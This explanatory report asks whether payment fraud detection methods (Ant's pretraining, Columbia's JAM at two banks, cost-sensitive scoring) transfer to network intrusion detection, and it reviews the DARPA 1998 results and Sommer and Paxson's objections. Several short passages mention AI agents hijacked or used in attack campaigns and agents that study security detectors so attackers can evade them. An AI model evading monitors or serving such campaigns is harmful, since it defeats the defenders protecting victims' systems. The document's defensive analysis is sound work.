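Training first on payment histories also reduces the number of confirmed frauds a model needs. Ant's Hong Kong business had only 732 in its training data. When a model already trained on payment histories used about 73 of them, the 0.5% of cases it ranked riskiest contained 28% of the fraud. The same design without the earlier training reached only 10% with all 732. The benefit was smaller in Ant's two other test groups, where the earlier training raised the share from 7.8% to 9.6% and from 8.1% to 14.3% when every label was available.

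## Whether fraud detection methods work on intrusions

The learning methods used in payment fraud detection, and the rules for setting thresholds and handling late or missing labels, are more likely to carry over to intrusions than the trained models are. A trained card-fraud model is of no direct use to a security team because its inputs include an amount, a merchant and a card, which log records don't contain. The methods and rules may carry over because fraud and intrusion detectors both score events and pass those above a threshold to someone who can check them.

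### The case for treating intrusion as fraud

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) discusses computer intrusion as one kind of fraud, alongside card fraud, telephone fraud and money laundering. These fields use similar tools and share several difficulties: criminals adapt, normal behaviour changes, and nobody knows how many cases go undetected.

The closest parallel is superimposed fraud, in which a thief uses a telephone account while its owner still uses it. An intruder with an employee's password can share the employee's account in much the same way. In a comment published with the paper, Foster Provost says that a definition of this fraud he wrote earlier with Tom Fawcett also covered some intrusions.

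Provost nevertheless asks whether fraud problems are only superficially alike. An important difference here is whether the victim notices. Customers report some frauds after seeing strange calls on their bills, but a victim may never notice that someone copied a file, because the original stays in place and the copying adds nothing to a bill.

### JAM at two banks

The JAM project (Java Agents for Meta-Learning), led from Columbia University, tried the same approach on fraud and intrusion detection. *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection* (Stolfo, Fan and colleagues, 2000) reports the results. Two American banks, Chase and First Union, each supplied half a million card payments from one year. Fraud made up 20% of Chase's records and 15% of First Union's, far more than in ordinary card traffic.

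The team trained many models on different samples of the payments, then trained another model, called a meta-classifier, to combine their predictions. The team measured the results in money. A missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, and a check costs a fixed sum whether or not the payment is fraudulent, so the detector ignores any payment too small to be worth checking. If a check costs $75 (an invented figure, since the banks keep theirs secret), catching a $400 fraud saves $325, a false alarm on a large payment loses $75, and a $50 fraud goes through unchecked.

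The frauds in the Chase test came to about $1.47 million. Chase's records included a score from the bank's commercial fraud detector, so the team could work out which threshold would have saved the most and compare that with its own models:

| Detector | Accuracy | Savings | Share of the money at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial system at its best threshold | 85.7% | $682,000 | 46% |
| Best single JAM model | 88.8% | $840,000 | 57% |
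| 50 Chase models combined | 89.6% | $818,000 | 56% |
| 110 models from both banks combined | 89.7% | $800,000 | 54% |
| 63 models from both banks, after pruning | 89.7% | $877,000 | 60% |

The best JAM result saved 29% more than the commercial system. Both systems' results are optimistic, because the commercial system's threshold was chosen in hindsight and JAM's figures come from the best of a large number of experiments.

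Accuracy was a poor guide to savings. A combination of 50 models gave more correct verdicts than the best single model but saved $22,000 less, because the training rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the money involved. The team later tried AdaCost, a learning method that gives expensive mistakes more weight in the next round of training. It consistently reduced losses, but only by around 3%.

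The high share of fraud in the data also makes the savings look better than a bank could expect. The published figures imply that the 50 combined models caught about 67% of frauds and wrongly flagged 4.7% of genuine payments. At those rates, 78% of alerts would be correct with 20% fraud, but only about 0.2% would be correct at the European average of 0.015%. A bank would therefore need a much higher threshold for flagging payments, and would catch fewer frauds as a result.

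JAM also tested whether models trained at one bank could be used at the other, which would let banks learn from each other's frauds without sharing customers' data. The banks' records differed in one field, which counted the same event over different periods, and First Union lacked two of Chase's fields. The team converted the counts with a formula and trained extra models to estimate the missing values. With those estimates, adding Chase's models raised First Union's savings from $944,000 to $963,000, out of $1.085 million at risk. Without the estimates, adding Chase's models did not help, and savings were $942,000.

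The evidence from Chase is weaker. Adding First Union's models reduced savings until Stolfo and colleagues pruned the combined set. They give no result for a pruned set of Chase models alone, so the improvement may have come from the pruning.

### The same approach on network traffic

DARPA, which partly funded JAM, encouraged the team to try detecting intrusions next. The team entered DARPA's 1998 evaluation, whose artificial traffic had the faults described earlier. Its models were trained on seven weeks of labelled traffic and tested on two weeks of unlabelled traffic.

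The banks had supplied records with about 30 fields that their staff had refined over years. The network data came as raw packets, and Lee, Stolfo and Mok say in *Mining in a Data-flow Environment* that they had to invent their own record format, which is why they consider the problem harder than detecting phone fraud. Their program summarised each connection in a record, searched for patterns frequent in attacks but absent from normal traffic, and turned these into new features. In one kind of flooding attack, many half-open connections to one machine arrive within two seconds, so the program added a count of recent connections to the same machine and the share of them that were half-open.

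The method found patterns for floods and scans, which make many connections. It found none for break-ins by outsiders or for users who seize administrator rights, because these attacks usually take one connection and hide in its contents. The team had to design features for these attacks by hand, such as the number of failed logins.

Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, published the official results. These are the best detection rates that any system working from network traffic, with or without records from the machines, achieved on each type of attack:

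| Type of attack | Attacks in the test | Best detection rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for weaknesses | 17 | Almost 97% | About 8 |
| A user seizing administrator rights | 38 | About 70% | Under 4 |
| Disrupting a service | 43 | 65% | Very few |
| An outsider gaining access | 22 | Under 35% | – |

Columbia's data-mining system ranked second overall in the official comparison, but Stolfo and colleagues say it performed best. They also say it was among the best two in all but one category. Across all 120 attacks, it caught 64% with 20 false alarms a day. A system of hand-written rules caught about 75% with fewer than two false alarms a day, although it also used records from inside one of the machines. With network traffic alone, the two systems caught similar shares of attacks.

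A method from fraud detection roughly matched expert rules, which is a success for a first attempt. But the test contained 12 attacks a day. With one attack a year, 20 false alarms a day would add up to 7,300 a year, against an average of 0.64 detected attacks. Precision would be about 0.009%, close to the 0.01% of the hypothetical company's monitor.

The systems also did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. At ten false alarms a day, the two best systems in each category caught on average between 63% and 93% of attacks whose types were in the training data. They caught less than 25% of new attacks by outsiders, and less than 25% of new attacks that disrupted a service. Almost every system missed an attack that sent one user about 10,000 identical emails in a few seconds.

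Results on familiar attacks can hide this weakness. Lee and Fan report in *Mining System Audit Data* that a single model trained on the same DARPA data recognised at least 91% of connections for 21 of 22 known attack types. They still call the official overall detection rate, below 70%, "hardly satisfactory" for critical systems, and conclude that finding new attacks needs anomaly detection. The follow-on project moved in that direction, and its final report, by Lee and colleagues, describes detectors for unusual values in packet headers and in the commands inside packets.

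Speed was another obstacle. A card payment could wait five seconds for a decision. The team's first real-time intrusion detector waited for each connection to end and then calculated statistics on its recent neighbours. In heavy traffic this took so long that many later attacks were over before the detector examined them. Lee and colleagues then planned to run tests that took little computation first. For example, a connection that sent data could not be part of a port scan, so the detector could skip the rules for port scans.

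### Replacing the payment amount

JAM's cost model relied on knowing the amount of each payment. Lee, Fan and colleagues, in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, replaced it with three estimates: the damage an attack would do, the cost of responding, and the cost of running the detector. They gave each type of attack points for damage and response:

| Attack | Damage | Response |
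|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights, gained from another machine | 100 | 60 |
| Administrator rights, gained by a local user | 100 | 40 |
| Outsider gains ordinary access in several steps | 50 | 40 |
| Outsider gains ordinary access in one step | 50 | 20 |
| Flooding a service | 30 | 15 |
| Crashing a system with a few packets | 30 | 10 |
| Slow scan | 2 | 7 |
| Fast scan | 2 | 5 |

The system then multiplies both scores by the target's importance, which ranges from 1 for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall. A flood would do 150 points of damage to a firewall and 60 to a Unix workstation, which has an importance of 2. The system responds only if the damage score is at least as high as the response score. Otherwise it just logs the attack.

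On test data from the 1998 DARPA set, ignoring every attack would have led to a loss of 38,256 points, compared with 24,046 for a perfect detector that followed the response rule. The best model achieved 96% of that possible reduction when it followed the rule and 78% when it responded to everything it detected.

This result is weak evidence about real losses, because the gain follows from the assigned scores. Importance multiplies the damage and response scores equally, so it never changes the decision whether to respond. Scans are the only attacks in the table with a higher score for response than for damage, so the whole improvement comes from not responding to them. Lee and colleagues suggest deciding first which attacks to ignore and then choosing scores to match. A bank instead starts with the transaction amount and then decides whether to check.

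Scoring each attack separately also leaves out how the stages of an intrusion are connected. If an intruder scans a network, gets in and then takes over a server, the model treats these as three attacks. The scan gets only two points for damage, although detecting it may be the first chance to prevent the break-in and the takeover. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that most monitors of the time worked this way and leave whole sequences to future work.

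The third estimate, operating cost, was more useful. It was 1 for features that needed only a connection's first packet and 100 for features that needed many earlier connections. Running the models with low operating costs first, and the others only when a verdict was uncertain, cut the average operating cost by up to 79%, with little change in damage and response costs. Payment detectors and AI companies' monitors are layered in a similar way, so this part of the design seems to transfer well.

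Intrusion detection can use the general rule from fraud detection of comparing a check's cost with the loss it prevents, but it can't reuse the numbers. Stolfo, Lee and colleagues (2001) say in *Data Mining-based Intrusion Detectors* that each site must decide what its own systems are worth, so the estimates have to be local.

### Sommer and Paxson's objections

*Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, made the best-known argument against expecting such methods to work on intrusions. It gave five reasons why machine learning had succeeded commercially in product recommendations, text recognition and spam filtering, while intrusion monitors in actual use still relied mostly on signatures.

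The first objection is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new, as anomaly detection requires. The 1998 results support this, as do Zaro's more recent tests on attack types left out of training. But not every intruder does something new. Bolton and Hand quote researchers who argued in 1994 that a small number of known attacks caused most break-ins. The objection is therefore much stronger when the intruder is a careful spy than when it is someone guessing passwords.

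Errors also do more harm here than in most commercial uses. A poor book recommendation is nearly harmless, while a false alert takes an analyst's time and a missed attack may be disastrous. But this doesn't always count against detection, because under the cost rule described earlier, the greater harm from missed attacks also justifies checking more false alerts.

Sommer and Paxson call their third problem the semantic gap. A detector reports that something is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it breaks the organisation's rules. Banks can close much of this gap by asking the customer whether they made the transaction. Language models could help analysts close it for intrusions, but several of the triage systems described earlier dismissed many real attacks.

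Network traffic also varies more than people expect, even within one organisation. Averaging over longer periods gives steadier measurements, but the monitor may then react too late. Bank customers change their habits too, but payment records keep the same form.

The last objection is that detectors are hard to test, because good public data are scarce and attackers adapt. Card thieves adapt too, so adaptation alone does not distinguish intrusion from fraud. Sommer and Paxson thought evasion of a particular detector was a small risk at many sites, because most attackers took whatever victims they could find and would not study one monitor closely. AI may increase that risk, because agents can study detectors for attackers, as the Russian-linked group's agents did with security products.

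Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to aim machine learning at one well-defined threat and to understand why a detector works, rather than to abandon machine learning. That advice suits a detector for password guessing better than one meant to catch any intrusion.

### Moving a detector to another network

Chase's models helped First Union only after the team had estimated two missing fields, even though both banks were recording the same kind of event. Networks differ from each other more than the two banks did. In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), Cantone, Marrocco and Bria trained detectors on one public intrusion dataset and tested them on others. The detectors were nearly perfect on the dataset they had trained on, but did about as well as chance on the others, except for a few combinations of attacks and datasets.

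Similarly, in two tests described earlier, the Hybrid-NIDS classifier missed almost every attack in new laboratory traffic, and detectors trained on AgentDrift to spot hijacked AI agents did no better than guessing on AgentDojo.

A detector can fail to transfer in two ways, which need different remedies. In the first, all the scores shift, but the detector may still score attacks higher than harmless events. A local team can then fix it by setting a new threshold from its own harmless activity. The Hybrid-NIDS classifier raised no false alerts, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the attacks it missed, but we can't tell from the reported counts. In the second, the detector no longer ranks attacks above harmless events, as happened on AgentDojo. No threshold will help then, and the team has to retrain the model.

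Retraining needs labels, which the hypothetical company does not have. Payment companies reduce that need by first training on unlabelled histories, after which about 73 confirmed frauds were enough for Ant's Hong Kong model. Training first on a company's ordinary logs might also reduce the number of labels needed to detect intrusions, but this is an inference from payments, and the company would still take 73 years to collect 73 confirmed intrusions.

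### Which assumptions hold for which attacks

Fraud detection methods rely on six conditions that card payments at least roughly meet. The table shows how far each condition seems to hold for three kinds of attack. Its entries are inferences, and the evidence for them follows.

| Condition | Password guessing | Rare targeted intrusion | AI-run campaign against many victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many labelled examples | Yes, for failed guesses | No | If victims pool their records |
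| A fixed record format | Yes | No | Within one product |
| Largely independent events | No, but counting them works | No | No |
| A known loss | Only roughly | No | An average, after many cases |
| Repeated attack patterns | Yes | Seldom | In part |
| Cheap checks | Yes | Seldom | Sometimes, but they must be fast |

### Labels and formats

A login system automatically labels failed password guesses, but a correct guess is harder to label because it looks like an ordinary login. For targeted intrusions, labels arrive late or never. Payment companies often treat undisputed transactions as harmless after a month. A company that treated network activity the same way would train its monitor to classify most espionage as normal, because spies typically go unnoticed for much longer.

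Stolfo and colleagues suggest that researchers can also make labels by running a newly discovered attack in an isolated laboratory and labelling the records it leaves. They adapted JAM's way of combining models so that a small model of the new attack could be added to an existing detector. In simulations, adding the small model was about as accurate as retraining the whole detector and about 150 times faster.

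Such quick updates could help defend against AI-run campaigns, because records of the first attacks could benefit later victims. At the pace of the ARTEX campaign, which breached about 140 targets in 11 days, a service that pooled victims' records would take less than a month to collect the 300 cases needed to test for a 1% miss rate. But all 300 would come from one group using one tool, so they would be much weaker evidence of how well the detector would handle the next group. Law may also prevent organisations from merging their records, as Lee and Fan point out. Exchanging models instead of data, as JAM does, is one way to avoid merging records, although JAM's measured benefit was small even between two banks.

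Login records have a fairly fixed format of account, address, time and result, but a targeted intrusion leaves traces in many kinds of log. Lee and Fan could not apply their pattern-mining programs to the contents of packets because the contents had no fixed format. Language models can read free text, so a fixed format probably matters less now than in 2001, at least for the few events worth the cost of running a model. In a campaign against one product, such as the attacks on ConnectWise customers, all the victims' records should look alike, and the supplier is in the best position to compare them.

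### Independence and losses

Although a thief often tries several cards, most payment frauds have little to do with one another, so a bank's losses and its detector's mistakes tend to average out. The steps of a targeted intrusion depend on each other, so a monitor that scores each step separately discards much of the evidence.

In a large campaign, the victims' risks are also linked. Suppose a monitor protects 100 companies and has a 10% chance of missing an attack on any one of them. If each company is attacked once and the attacks are independent, the monitor will probably miss about ten. If the attacks are identical copies and the companies have similar records, there may be a 10% chance that it misses all 100. The average number of missed attacks is the same, but missing all 100 at once could bankrupt an insurer or a supplier.

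The loss from a guessed password is uncertain too, but a temporary lock or a request for a second proof of identity is so minor a burden that a rough estimate of the loss is enough. The loss from a targeted intrusion can range from almost nothing to billions of dollars. A campaign with many victims would let analysts calculate an average loss, though one company's loss could still be far from it.

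The JAM paper by Stolfo and colleagues proposes, but does not test, another way of setting thresholds that might also work for intrusions. Thieves can learn how much they can steal without setting off a check, so a bank could vary that limit unpredictably. Varying the threshold could also work against people who guess passwords every day and notice when they get caught. It would do less against a spy who attacks once and so can't learn the threshold. An AI-run campaign could learn from its first victims and adjust its behaviour for the rest, so varying thresholds between companies might help.

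### Repetition and cheap checks

JAM provides direct evidence of how repetition affects detection. Its pattern search worked only for floods and scans, and it missed some of the scans. Those scans made only one connection a minute, which left no pattern within two seconds, so the team also looked at the last 100 connections to the same machine. A password guesser can also escape a short time window by slowing down.

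In AI-run campaigns, the tools and stages of attack recur, but according to Clark, the exact commands change. A model trained on one victim's records would therefore have to learn the stages rather than the commands, and none of the published cases tests whether a model can do this.

In everyday work, payments and intrusions differ most in how long an alarm takes to check. A cardholder can confirm a purchase in a few seconds, but Lee and Fan cite an industry survey in which an operator spent an average of an hour on each alarm. At that rate, the 20 false alarms a day from Columbia's system would take 20 hours to investigate, which is a full day's work for two and a half analysts.

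Companies can apply the banks' method to logins by asking the account's owner to confirm on another device. This handles most password guessing and would also stop some targeted intruders and AI agents that rely on stolen passwords. It fails if the intruder has stolen a session that the owner already confirmed, or if the owner approves the request by mistake. If the account belongs to a backup program or one of the company's own AI agents, there is no person to ask, so an analyst has to work out what the program was supposed to be doing, which may take longer than the attack.
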